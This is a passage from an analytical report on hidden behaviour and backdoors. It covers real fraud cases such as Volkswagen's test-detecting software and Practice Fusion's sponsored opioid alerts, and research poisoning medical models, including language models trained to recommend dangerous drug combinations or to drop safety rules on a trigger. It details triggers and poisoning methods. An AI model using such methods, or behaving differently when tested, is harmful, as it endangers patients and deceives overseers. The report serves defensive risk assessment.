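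$$(0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2)\,\sigma^2 = 0.4\,\sigma^2$$

The variance has quadrupled, although each of the ten models is as accurate as before. Two Sigma's system is surely more complicated, but the SEC alleges this general kind of effect, saying that the firm traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that its strategies were not designed to produce.

Comparing models with each other might reveal the problem, which testing one model at a time would miss. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reports that the alleged scheme began to unravel in 2023, when employees noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with others than expected. Authorities say Wu then made further changes to conceal the earlier ones.

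Wu received about $23 million for 2022, a figure prosecutors call inflated. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Other accounts made unintended gains, which Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment* puts at $450 million, some of it in funds in which employees invest. These gains did not help the clients who lost money, so it would be wrong to subtract one figure from the other and conclude that the episode made money.

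In a December 2023 court filing quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), Wu denied responsibility for the losses. He blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls", its reckless investment decisions and a feud between its two founders. He also said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval.

He has a point about the controls. The SEC found that Two Sigma employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some models by March 2019 and that the firm waited until August 2023 to address them. Many employees had unrestricted access to a database that held the parameters of some trading models. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties to settle these charges and a separate one about whistleblowers. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that the firm neither admitted nor denied them. The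 weak controls explain how somebody could have altered the models, but they don't settle whether Wu deceived the firm about what he had done. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges in September 2025, and no trial appears to have taken place since.

Of the five cases, this one is the closest to tampering with a learned model. It resembles a corrupted update, because the models in use were no longer the ones the firm had approved. Comparing the live parameters with the approved ones would have exposed the change, whatever its purpose. However, the alleged changes had no trigger. They affected forecasts all the time, so ordinary trading produced evidence of them. If they had taken effect only in rare market conditions, the employees would have had much less to notice.

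### A prescribing alert with a secret sponsor

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for patient records. It earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that appeared on screen while a doctor was seeing a patient. Purdue Pharma, maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, paid $959,700 for a set of pain alerts and a related study.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes three alerts. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of options. One option was opioid therapy, including the extended-release kind that Purdue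 sold, and it was presented as equal to physical therapy or ordinary painkillers. The opioid option appeared even for patients who had never taken an opioid and whose pain was not severe.

Doctors could see the alerts but not who had paid for them or helped design them. A Purdue marketing employee, who was not a physician, had asked for extended-release opioids to appear in the workflow. Practice Fusion had estimated that the alerts would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. But under the contract, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of Purdue's products. In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids. Staff at both companies read that advice while designing the alerts but left it out.

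The alerts ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. In December 2016 a lawyer for Purdue expressed reservations and considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The public learned of it in January 2020 through a federal investigation, as the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) recounts. Two other record-software vendors had already reached settlements, in 2017 and 2019, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020).

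In its criminal charges, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) estimated that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions for extended-release opioids. It based this on the fact that doctors who received the alerts prescribed these drugs at a higher rate. This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment, since doctors whose patients are often in pain would probably both see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. A poster by the two companies reported that the share of care plans recording opioid therapy fell from 33.1% to 20.2%, but it counted care plan entries rather than prescriptions and left out extended-release drugs.

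Practice Fusion's private analysis is harder to dismiss. In December 2016, the company told Purdue that prescribing had generally shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alerts began. The analysis also found that only 39.17% of patients on the extended-release drugs reported less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Prosecutors did not estimate how many patients became addicted or died.

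If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000, there was one extra prescription for every 2,300 to 11,500 alerts. No doctor could have noticed an effect that small in their own practice. A dermatologist who had used the software for five years told the Los Angeles Times that she didn't recall seeing such an alert.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million but admitted only the opioid arrangement, and similar claims about 13 other deals with drug companies remained allegations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Purdue's chairman later admitted in court that one purpose of the alerts was to sell more opioids, according to the department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the conduct predated the purchase, though the alerts kept running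 into 2019. In 2022 prosecutors accused Practice Fusion of obstructing the outside body meant to oversee it. The company denied breaking its agreement but paid a $200,000 fine to resolve the dispute, according to EHRIntelligence's *US Attorney Alleges EHR Vendor Practice Fusion Violated DPA*.

Reporting pain worked like a backdoor trigger that the victim supplies, because it was all a patient had to do to activate the alert. But this was not a backdoor in a model, since the activating condition was not secret and the alerts followed fixed rules that any programmer with access to the code could read. A learned model that favoured a sponsor's drug would have no written rule for investigators to find, and perhaps no menu for doctors to question.

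### A patient monitor that contacted a university

The CMS8000, a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, displays heart rate, blood oxygen and other vital signs. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* about two functions in the monitor's built-in software. One sent patient data to a fixed internet address after the monitor started up. The other could download files from the same address and overwrite the monitor's programs with them. The address belonged to a university, not a hospital or medical device maker.

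"Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a hidden way into a device, and no machine learning was involved. An outside researcher had reported a vulnerability and supplied records of odd network traffic, and CISA's staff found the function while checking Contec's repair. They connected a monitor to a simulated network, created a fictional patient and attached real sensors. The monitor immediately began sending the readings. In December 2024 Contec sent CISA a revised version that no longer switched on the network connection at start-up, but the suspect function still worked because it switched the connection on itself.

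CISA considered it very unlikely that the function was a legitimate way to update the monitor. The function did not check that files were genuine, track versions or record what it had replaced. A hospital would have no way of knowing which software its monitors were running.

The security company Claroty examined the same software and disagreed, concluding in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that the cause was most likely insecure design. SecurityBrief UK reports that Contec and its resellers had listed the addresses in their manuals and advised customers to use them when setting up their central monitoring systems. An update also requires somebody to press a physical button while the monitor starts, according to Claroty's analysis as reproduced by KBI.Media. Tenable's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-0626*, likewise states that the function starts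 when a user tries to update the device from a menu.

Claroty's explanation of the motive seems more likely. The manual lists the address, which someone planting a backdoor would be unlikely to disclose, and the missing checks that CISA lists are at least as typical of careless engineering as of malice. CISA also saw the monitors try to reach the university but saw no traffic coming back. The motive matters little to a hospital, though, because whoever controlled that address could receive patient data and perhaps replace the monitor's software. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* warns that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at the same time.

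Claroty demonstrated an attack on the monitor at a conference in 2022, more than two years before the official warning. At the time of the warning, the US Food and Drug Administration knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the flaw, and nobody has identified anyone who gained from it. Both sides in this dispute could read the instructions, yet they disagreed about whether the behaviour was deliberate. That would be even harder to judge from a neural network's weights.

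### Cars that detected an emissions test

Volkswagen began selling a new generation of diesel cars in the United States in 2008. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Software in the engine's control computer detected the test from signals such as speed, running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. It let the emission controls work fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

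In its 2017 plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors turned to the software after realising that their engineers could not design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter American emissions limits and attract enough buyers. The software let the company sell cars that it could not honestly have certified.

Volkswagen's software was written by hand rather than learned, but it clearly shows how hidden behaviour can pass a test. As in *BadNets*, the test set contained no input with the trigger. A backdoor attacker usually ensures this by choosing a rare trigger, but Volkswagen's software recognised the test set and treated everything else as the trigger, so the bad behaviour was the default. This design works only if the developer knows the test conditions in advance, as carmakers do when regulators publish a standard procedure. Repeating the official test more often, or on more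 cars, would have produced the same passing result.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by testing diesel cars on American roads instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the tests, and the researchers were not looking for fraud. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met the standard. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models.

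By then the cars had been on sale for about seven years. Michael Horn, the chief executive of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. The company's plea agreement described a wider group that included supervisors. Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud.

Two studies by largely the same team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the early deaths caused by the excess emissions. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) combined the number of affected cars, their excess emissions and the distance driven, then modelled how the pollution spread and applied known relationships between air pollution and mortality. Its central estimate was 59 early deaths in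 the United States from emissions between 2008 and 2015, with a 95% range of 10 to 150. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues, 2017) estimated about 1,200 early deaths across Europe from cars sold in Germany alone.

Nobody can identify the people killed by Volkswagen's pollution, because death certificates don't separate its effects from those of other pollution. The harm is still well supported by measured emissions and a large body of evidence about air pollution. The case shows that hidden behaviour can kill people without causing any event that anyone would investigate.

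### Trains that stopped at rival workshops

In 2022 an independent repair company called SPS overhauled some Impuls passenger trains for the railway of Lower Silesia, having won the contract against their Polish manufacturer, Newag. SPS put the first trains back together according to the manual, but they would not move, and the onboard computers reported no fault that could explain it. SPS then hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers.

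Kowalczyk, Bazański and Stępniewicz (2023) extracted and analysed the trains' software and reported in *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains* that it contained hidden locks. One version disabled a train after it had stood still for a long period. Another contained the coordinates of repair workshops, including those of SPS and other competitors of Newag, and disabled a train that spent at least ten days at one of them. Some of the software also reported a false compressor fault from a certain date. Pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released the lock. The researchers found such locks in most of the roughly 30 trains they examined.

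These conditions closely resemble the environmental and date triggers that a backdoor in a model might use. A train could carry passengers normally for years before it met one of them. A test run on the railway would not reveal a lock that activates only after ten days in a competitor's workshop. The lock also makes the competitor look incompetent, so a railway would be less likely to suspect the manufacturer.

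Newag denies ever putting such functions in its software. It called the accusations defamatory, attributed them to a competitor's campaign and suggested that hackers had tampered with the trains. The researchers replied that they had not modified the code. They had also found the locks in trains belonging to several railways, and it is hard to see how SPS or its consultants could have planted them all. Newag's explanation therefore looks weak, though this doesn't prove who wrote or ordered the code.

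If the accusation is true, Newag stood to gain repair work that it had lost to cheaper bidders. The known harms are trains out of service and the cost of getting them running again. No injuries have been reported. In a second talk, *We've Not Been Trained for This* (2024), the three researchers said that railways had told members of the Polish parliament about paying Newag more than €20,000 for ten minutes' work to unlock one train.

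Newag sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. At the time of the second talk, in December 2024, the lawsuits were still under way, as were six official investigations, two of them criminal. No court had yet decided who was responsible for the locks.

### Which features the cases share

| Case | Learned model? | Hidden trigger? | Deliberate? | Passed its tests? | Harm |
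|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma | Yes | No | Alleged; Wu denies responsibility for the losses | Yes, before the alleged changes | At least $165 million in client losses, since repaid |
| Practice Fusion | No | No, the condition was visible and only the sponsor was secret | Yes, admitted | Certified, though prosecutors alleged that it misled the certifier on other features | Tens of thousands of extra opioid prescriptions, by prosecutors' estimate |
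| Contec | No | Disputed | Disputed; probably poor design | Unclear | None known |
| Volkswagen | No | Yes, with normal driving as the trigger | Yes, admitted | Yes | Estimates of 59 early deaths in the US and 1,200 in Europe |
| Newag | No | Yes, according to the researchers | Alleged; Newag denies it | Yes, in normal service | Trains out of service; unlocking fees |

Together, these cases include most parts of a backdoor attack, but no single case has them all. The only one with a learned model has no trigger, and the two with the clearest triggers involved ordinary code. It would therefore be a mistake to present the total of the harms in the last column as harm caused by backdoors. The cases do show that people have been willing to use hidden behaviour to deceive their customers, employers or regulators when they expected to profit.

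In the four cases that involve an accusation of deliberate concealment, the accused did not have to break in. Wu allegedly had permission to work on the models, and in the other three cases the company supplied the product itself. Much security work aims to keep outsiders out, but a backdoor could also come from an insider or a vendor. A vendor can hide behaviour in its own model without poisoning a public dataset or stealing a password, and can sign the altered file with its genuine credentials.

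Profit was the admitted or alleged motive in the same four cases, and it probably influenced how the hidden behaviour worked, because someone who wants to keep earning from it has a reason to avoid dramatic failures. The models kept trading after Wu's alleged changes, Practice Fusion's alerts left the final decision to the doctor, and Volkswagen's cars drove well. Even the trains could run again after an expensive visit from the manufacturer. But such cases are also easier to find, because years of payments and emails leave a record for investigators. A saboteur who acted once and wanted no money would leave fewer records, so five known cases are poor evidence that sabotage is rare.

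The hidden behaviour took a long time to discover. Wu's alleged changes lasted 21 months and Practice Fusion's alerts almost three years, while Volkswagen's software escaped official notice for about seven. It is less certain when Newag's alleged locks began, but the public did not hear of them until more than a year after SPS first had trouble. The people who discovered the behaviour either made a comparison that the normal checks did not include or could read code or internal emails. Two Sigma's employees compared models with each other, and the researchers in West Virginia compared emissions on the road with emissions in the laboratory. Both kinds of comparison would also be possible with a neural network. The Dragon Sector team found map coordinates written into the software, but a trained model would contain nothing so easy to read.

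## What could a backdoor do in healthcare?

A backdoor in a hospital's model can change only the model's output. It harms a patient only if the trigger appears in that patient's data, the output changes, a person or another program acts on that output, and the action leaves the patient worse off. Researchers have shown many times that a trigger can change a medical model's output. None of the experiments described here took place in a working hospital or measured what happened to patients, so the later steps are inferred. The best real-world evidence about those steps comes from Practice Fusion, whose sponsored alerts appear to have changed what doctors prescribed, but those alerts were ordinary software.

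### Risk scores from health records

Hospitals use risk scores to estimate which patients are likely to die or deteriorate. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2022), Joe, Park and colleagues planted backdoors in models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,293 hospital stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The models received 17 measurements per patient, such as blood pressure and a coma score, for each of the first 48 hours in intensive care.

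The trigger was a pattern of missing values. Staff don't measure everything every hour, so about 57% of the cells in these tables are empty. Software fills each gap with the last recorded value or, if there isn't one, with a default. It also produces a second table of the same size, called a mask, with a 1 for each measured value and a 0 for each filled gap. Developers often give the mask to the model too, because it makes predictions more accurate. The mask has 48 × 17 = 816 cells, and the trigger was a particular arrangement of ones and zeros. A random arrangement would have looked odd to anyone inspecting the data, so the researchers trained a small neural network on genuine masks to generate a realistic one.

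They then applied this mask to some training records, reversed their labels and trained four kinds of model. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the simplest model, a linear one, gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98% of records with the trigger. An earlier attack by Joe and others, which changed the measurements themselves, needed 3% of the data poisoned to reach the same success rate. The backdoor could make a model predict death for patients who survived or survival for patients who died.

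The researchers measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how well a model picks out the patients who died. The backdoor lowered the score on records without the trigger by only about 0.01 on average. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the score on records with the trigger fell by as much as 0.45, to below the 0.115 that random guessing would achieve. The drop was this large because the test put the trigger in every record of the class under attack. An attacker who used the trigger on one patient a month would barely change the hospital's overall statistics.

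The attack was easier to notice when the researchers poisoned 5% of the data to make models overlook deaths, because the models also performed worse on clean records. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, and relabelling so many of them left too few correctly labelled deaths to learn from. The same would probably apply to any rare condition.

Joe and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to patients weighing more than 80 kg. When they poisoned only the records of heavier patients, the models also made wrong predictions for lighter patients with the trigger. To prevent this, they had to add records of lighter patients that contained the trigger but had correct labels, at a rate of 2.5%. This made the attack more selective, although in the version that hid deaths, the linear model and the simplest neural network still did better than random guessing on the heavier patients. Targeting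 one group therefore requires control over more of the training data than a general attack does.

Nobody could plausibly produce this trigger by hand in a real hospital, because two days of charting would have to match a pattern of 816 cells. An attacker would more likely alter the data in the software that passes records to the model, which would also leave the chart that nurses read unchanged. The attack may fail if the developers didn't give the model the mask.

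The effect of a wrong score on the patient is also unclear. The researchers suggest that an attacker could delay care for emergency patients, but the patients in this dataset were already in intensive care, where monitoring would continue despite a low score. A false score would matter more if staff used it to decide whether to send a specialist team to a patient on a general ward, or who should wait in an emergency department.

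Triggers are easier to supply in written notes. In Lyu's attack on clinical notes, anyone who could type "mn" or "cf" into a note could activate the backdoor. But the attack also adjusted the model's attention, which determines how much weight each word gets, to concentrate on the trigger. That requires control over the training procedure, which a clerk who can only add notes wouldn't have.

### Scans and tissue slides

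Medical imaging has attracted more of this research, and *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) calls it an established field. The newer experiments concern foundation models, large models that developers train on captioned medical images and hospitals then adapt to their own tasks. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues showed in *BAPLe* (MICCAI 2024) that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the adaptation step alone.

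The attacked models classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each possible diagnosis and choosing the closest match. A developer can adapt such a model without changing the model itself, by tuning a short string of numbers placed before each description. Researchers call this string a learned prompt, though users don't type it. Its size is about 0.1% of the model's parameter count. A hospital with little expertise might send a few labelled images to a contractor to have a prompt tuned, and the attack assumes that this contractor is malicious.

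The contractor tunes the prompt $p$ and a faint layer of noise $\delta$ together, by solving

$$\min_{p,\,\delta}\ \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f(x;p),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(B(x);p),\,t\big)$$

Here $f(x;p)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, and $L$ is a penalty that grows as the answer moves away from the desired one. The first sum is small when the model gives the correct label $y$ for ordinary images. The second is small when it gives the attacker's label $t$ for $B(x)$, which is image $x$ with the noise and a small patch added. The patch can look like the logos and markers often found on medical images, and a limit on the noise $\delta$ keeps it too faint to see.

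In one experiment with 288 images of nine tissue types from colorectal cancer samples, poisoning 8 images was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the main version of the attack succeeded on 90% to 100% of images with the trigger. On images without the trigger, accuracy was usually no more than two percentage points below that of an unpoisoned prompt, but in one case it dropped from 58.5% to 47.2%. Several of the unpoisoned models were too inaccurate to use, including one that classified only 35% of chest X-rays correctly.

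A high success rate on the tissue images exaggerates the medical danger. Hanif and colleagues averaged their results over every possible target label, so relabelling tumour as healthy tissue counts the same as confusing fat with muscle. A pathologist looks at a whole slide, which software divides into thousands of small pictures like these, and mislabelling one wouldn't change the diagnosis. The chest X-rays are closer to a clinical decision because each verdict is based on a single image.

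The contractor's prompt could also work on models it wasn't made for. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts and triggers made for one model, unchanged, on another. When a backdoor made for MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, was used on BioMedCLIP, a more general medical model, its success rate fell by less than 10 percentage points. The drop was much larger when a backdoor made for BioMedCLIP was used on MedCLIP. A poisoned prompt in a public library might therefore work at a hospital its author never targeted, or it might have very little effect there.

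The same team tried to repair backdoored prompts by training a replacement on a small set of clean images and pushing it away from the suspect prompt. On Covid X-rays, this cut the attack success rate from 99.6% to 5.1% for MedCLIP, but only from 100% to 54.4% for BioMedCLIP. The BioMedCLIP result is surprising if the backdoor is in the prompt, because the new prompt was trained only on clean images and the rest of the model was never altered. A likely explanation is that the noise, which the attacker tuned against this model, can fool it even without the backdoored prompt. If so, the attack is partly an adversarial example, and replacing the prompt cannot fully remove it.

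An attacker could place the trigger even earlier, in the raw measurements that a CT scanner takes before software turns them into an image. Yang, Chen and colleagues designed a trigger that survived this conversion in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*. It succeeded 98.4% of the time in a model that detects Covid, and the finished images looked normal. They scored 0.979 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Images made with the method from *BadNets*, the stop-sign study, scored 0.618 because they had visible artefacts.

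The CT dataset was small, with 104 people who had Covid and 56 who didn't. The researchers also divided it by image rather than by patient, so pictures of the same person were probably in both the training and test sets. This may be why the model without a backdoor was 99.8% accurate, and it makes the result a poor guide to performance on new patients. An attacker would need access to the scanner or its data connection, and would also have to get poisoned scans into the training data.

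In all these attacks, the scan the radiologist sees is nearly unchanged, so someone who reads it independently should still find the tumour. The harm therefore depends on how much people rely on the model, including through automation bias, and on the type of error. A false alarm usually leads to another scan or a biopsy, which gives doctors a chance to correct it. If the model wrongly clears a patient and everyone accepts the result, there may be no further test until symptoms appear.

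### Clinical language models

A language model can also be trained to give harmful medical advice and justify it. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the CT study, did this in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They summarised 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III and used 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. The poisoned answers discouraged Covid vaccination, ordered many unnecessary scans, or recommended ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that raises the risk of serious bleeding.

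| Share of test patients for whom GPT-4 recommended: | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccination | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| The dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| A CT scan | 58.2% | 88.6% |
| An MRI scan | 21.9% | 85.1% |

The attacked models' recommendations included ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. Standard medical exams would barely have revealed the change. GPT-4o, a later model, scored 78.9% on one set of exam questions after poisoned training on vaccine advice and 81.9% after clean training. A buyer couldn't have reliably detected the attack from the vaccine advice either, because unattacked models already differed widely. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended vaccination for every test patient and one version of Llama-2 for only 8%.

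These models had no separate trigger. They gave the harmful advice whenever they were asked for that kind of advice, so a hospital that asked the model the vaccine question for a few patients would have seen the problem. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. Its success rate for CT scans and X-rays rose until about 75% of the training examples were poisoned, and for vaccines and ultrasound it kept rising beyond that. One probable reason is that without a trigger, every clean example counteracts the poisoned ones.

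Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, also studied poisoning without a trigger. They replaced 0.001% of the words in a large training collection with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet did as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks. For the largest model in the 250-document study, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, or a few thousand web pages. Anyone asking about the affected topics could receive the bad advice, so the effects would be more widespread than a backdoor's and easier to find.

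Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited model weights directly instead of changing the training data. They inserted 1,025 false medical claims by changing about 1% of the weights. After one such edit, a model described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar, and consistently did so even when the researchers reworded the question. General language ability stayed the same. In a test based on US medical licensing questions, the edits changed 36% of another model's answers, though a changed answer isn't necessarily dangerous.

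A false fact about one drug resembles a backdoor because it has no effect until somebody asks about that drug. But a tester who asks about the drug will find it, whereas a backdoored model could answer correctly until the question also contained the trigger. None of these studies combined a false medical fact with a trigger. Doing so seems feasible, because Souly and colleagues trained a model to drop its safety rules only after a trigger, and other experiments have used company names and ordinary phrases as triggers. In a medical model, the trigger might be a diagnosis, a brand name or the name of a clinic.

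No one has tested whether a doctor would follow the advice. The danger of taking warfarin and ibuprofen together is well known, and a pharmacist or a prescribing system's interaction check should catch the combination. Neither would catch advice to choose one acceptable drug over another. The risk is greater when patients ask a chatbot directly, because no professional is there to object and they can buy ibuprofen without a prescription.

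### Eight scenarios and the claim about 100 to 500 samples

The most detailed attempt to connect such experiments with real hospitals is *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. They constructed eight attack scenarios, which they describe as hypothetical and "not documented incidents", and rated their confidence in each. None received a "high" rating, which required direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

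Five scenarios received a medium rating:

- An insider adds 250 to 300 images to a million-image collection, so that a pneumonia detector misses the disease in certain groups of patients.
- Somebody with access to doctors' feedback on a language model uses 100 to 200 biased examples to make it favour particular drugs.
- False feedback teaches a scheduling program to favour certain surgeons.
- One dishonest hospital corrupts a cancer classifier that 20 to 50 institutions train together.
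- An attacker inside a vendor poisons a model that 50 to 200 institutions use.

In one of the three scenarios with a low rating, 200 to 500 paid impostors visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. Transcription software adds the symptoms to their medical records, and the hospital later trains a model on those records. The researchers estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but that covers only payments to the impostors, any of whom could go to the police. The other two scenarios involve falsified records, one of organ transplants and the other of past decisions about scarce ventilators. Estimates that such attacks would go unnoticed for six months, a year or longer are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements.

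The study's central claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to plant a backdoor, no matter how large the training set is. If that were true of medical images, hospitals couldn't protect themselves by pooling more data, and a single technician could insert enough poisoned samples within weeks.

This claim has reasonable support for language models. The main source is the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, which covered only text and simple behaviours. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the result holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, but they extend the result to images without a similar caution.

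Their evidence for images is much weaker. They cite *BadNets* for the claim that an image model needs roughly 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether it learns from 10,000 images or a million. That study used handwritten digits and a few thousand traffic signs, and didn't compare training sets of those sizes. For vision transformers, a newer type of image model, they cite a paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced them. They also cite further studies in an appendix, and a 2021 benchmark for the more modest argument that percentages are a poor measure of the threat.

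Experiments on images suggest that the number of poisoned images an attack needs varies widely. Hanif and colleagues needed 8 out of 288. *Checkerboard* (2026), a study of ordinary photographs, reports success rates of up to 95.7% with 20 poisoned images in a collection of 50,000. In another setting, where the figures imply about 130,000 images, it used 520, which is 26 times as many poisoned images in a collection 2.6 times as large. The settings differed in other ways, including the strength of the trigger, so this comparison doesn't prove that the number has to grow with the collection, but it doesn't support a fixed number either.

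The pneumonia scenario has a further problem, which is that its trigger is common. The trigger phrase in the 250-document experiment never occurred in clean text, so nothing in the clean data contradicted the poisoned documents. Membership of a large group of patients is different. Suppose that a tenth of a million X-rays come from the targeted group and that 5% of those show pneumonia. The training set then contains 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images from this group. If an insider adds 250 more with the label "healthy", the share with the wrong label is

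$$\frac{250}{5000+250}\approx 4.8\%$$

A model trained on this data would still learn that such images nearly always show pneumonia. Joe and colleagues were able to target heavier patients only because they combined body weight with a rare pattern of missing values.

An insider could get around this by choosing a rare feature associated with the group, such as the marker that one clinic's X-ray machine prints in the corner, and then a few hundred images might well be enough. To settle the matter, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned X-rays fixed while increasing the clean ones from ten thousand to a million, once with a rare trigger and once with a common one. None of the imaging experiments described here did this. Until one does, 100 to 500 poisoned images is a fair guess for rare triggers in some medical datasets, but hospitals shouldn't treat it as a constant.

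### Which harms are credible?

Steering doctors toward particular drugs is the most credible harm that researchers have proposed. The trigger can be a diagnosis or a drug name, which doctors enter themselves, so the attacker doesn't need access to the hospital after planting the backdoor. Poisoned language models have already shown large changes in drug recommendations, and the Practice Fusion case shows that a drug company will pay for much smaller changes. To go unnoticed for long, the backdoor would have to promote drugs that are defensible for the patient, which also limits the harm to each patient. The total harm across patients could still be serious if the drug is addictive or if a cheaper one works better.

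A backdoor that made a model miss disease in a chosen group could do more damage to each victim. A 2026 review, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, mentions that a compromised model could produce wrong cancer-screening results for specific groups. Image models can recognise features that radiologists cannot see, such as a patient's race, so in principle a backdoor could respond to them. But the arithmetic above shows that this would be difficult for an attacker who can add only a few hundred images. It is more plausible if the attacker is a vendor or contractor who controls the training, or if the group is everyone scanned at one clinic. The imaging experiments support this narrower version fairly well, but only for what happens before a radiologist looks at the scan.

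A backdoor could plausibly distort triage where a score directly determines the order in which staff see patients. A correct diagnosis a few hours later may be too late for someone with sepsis or a stroke. The experiment with missing values shows that a trigger can push a score in either direction, but it used a mortality model, and none of the experiments covered here tested a triage queue. Poisoning a model that guides decisions about ventilators in a future pandemic is much more speculative. An attacker would have to corrupt records from a past crisis and wait for another, and a hospital would then have to trust a model trained on those records.

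Billing fraud gives the attacker an obvious reason to keep using the backdoor. A clinic could write the trigger into its own notes so that an insurer's model approves its claims, or a hospital's assistant could suggest scans that bring in money. Approving claims is technically similar to classifying clinical notes, which Lyu has shown to be vulnerable, and the poisoned GPT-4 models already recommended far more scans. The main victim would be whoever pays. Patients would suffer less directly, through false alarms, unneeded treatment and radiation from unnecessary CT scans.

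Harm to one named patient is the least convincing scenario. It is technically possible, since researchers have made a speech model respond to a single person's voice, and a name or record number could serve the same purpose. But the attacker would have to know in advance which hospital would treat the victim and which model it would use, and doctors examining the patient in person would have to miss the model's mistake. An attacker who can put a trigger in someone's scan or chart could often change it directly instead of poisoning a model months earlier.

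## What could a backdoor do in a self-driving or driver-assisted vehicle?

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how self-driving software usually divides the work of driving. Perception programs use cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances in three dimensions) to detect lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians. Prediction and planning programs forecast how other road users will move and pick a path that avoids them. Control programs set the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the car on that path. An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one model that turns sensor data into steering and throttle commands.

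A backdoor could sit at any of these points. A backdoor in perception can make the car follow a lane that doesn't exist and leave the road, even if the planning and control programs work perfectly. Those later programs might at least reject an implausible lane, but little comes after the control program that could reject a bad steering command. The danger also depends on whether the car has a driver. Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control (which holds a set distance from the car ahead) are driver-assistance features that a person has to supervise, whereas a robotaxi has no driver.

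*BadNets* used photographs of stop signs. Researchers have since tried backdoors on moving vehicles, and the tests closest to real road conditions have involved lane detection, the part of perception that finds lane lines in the camera image.

### Traffic cones and mud

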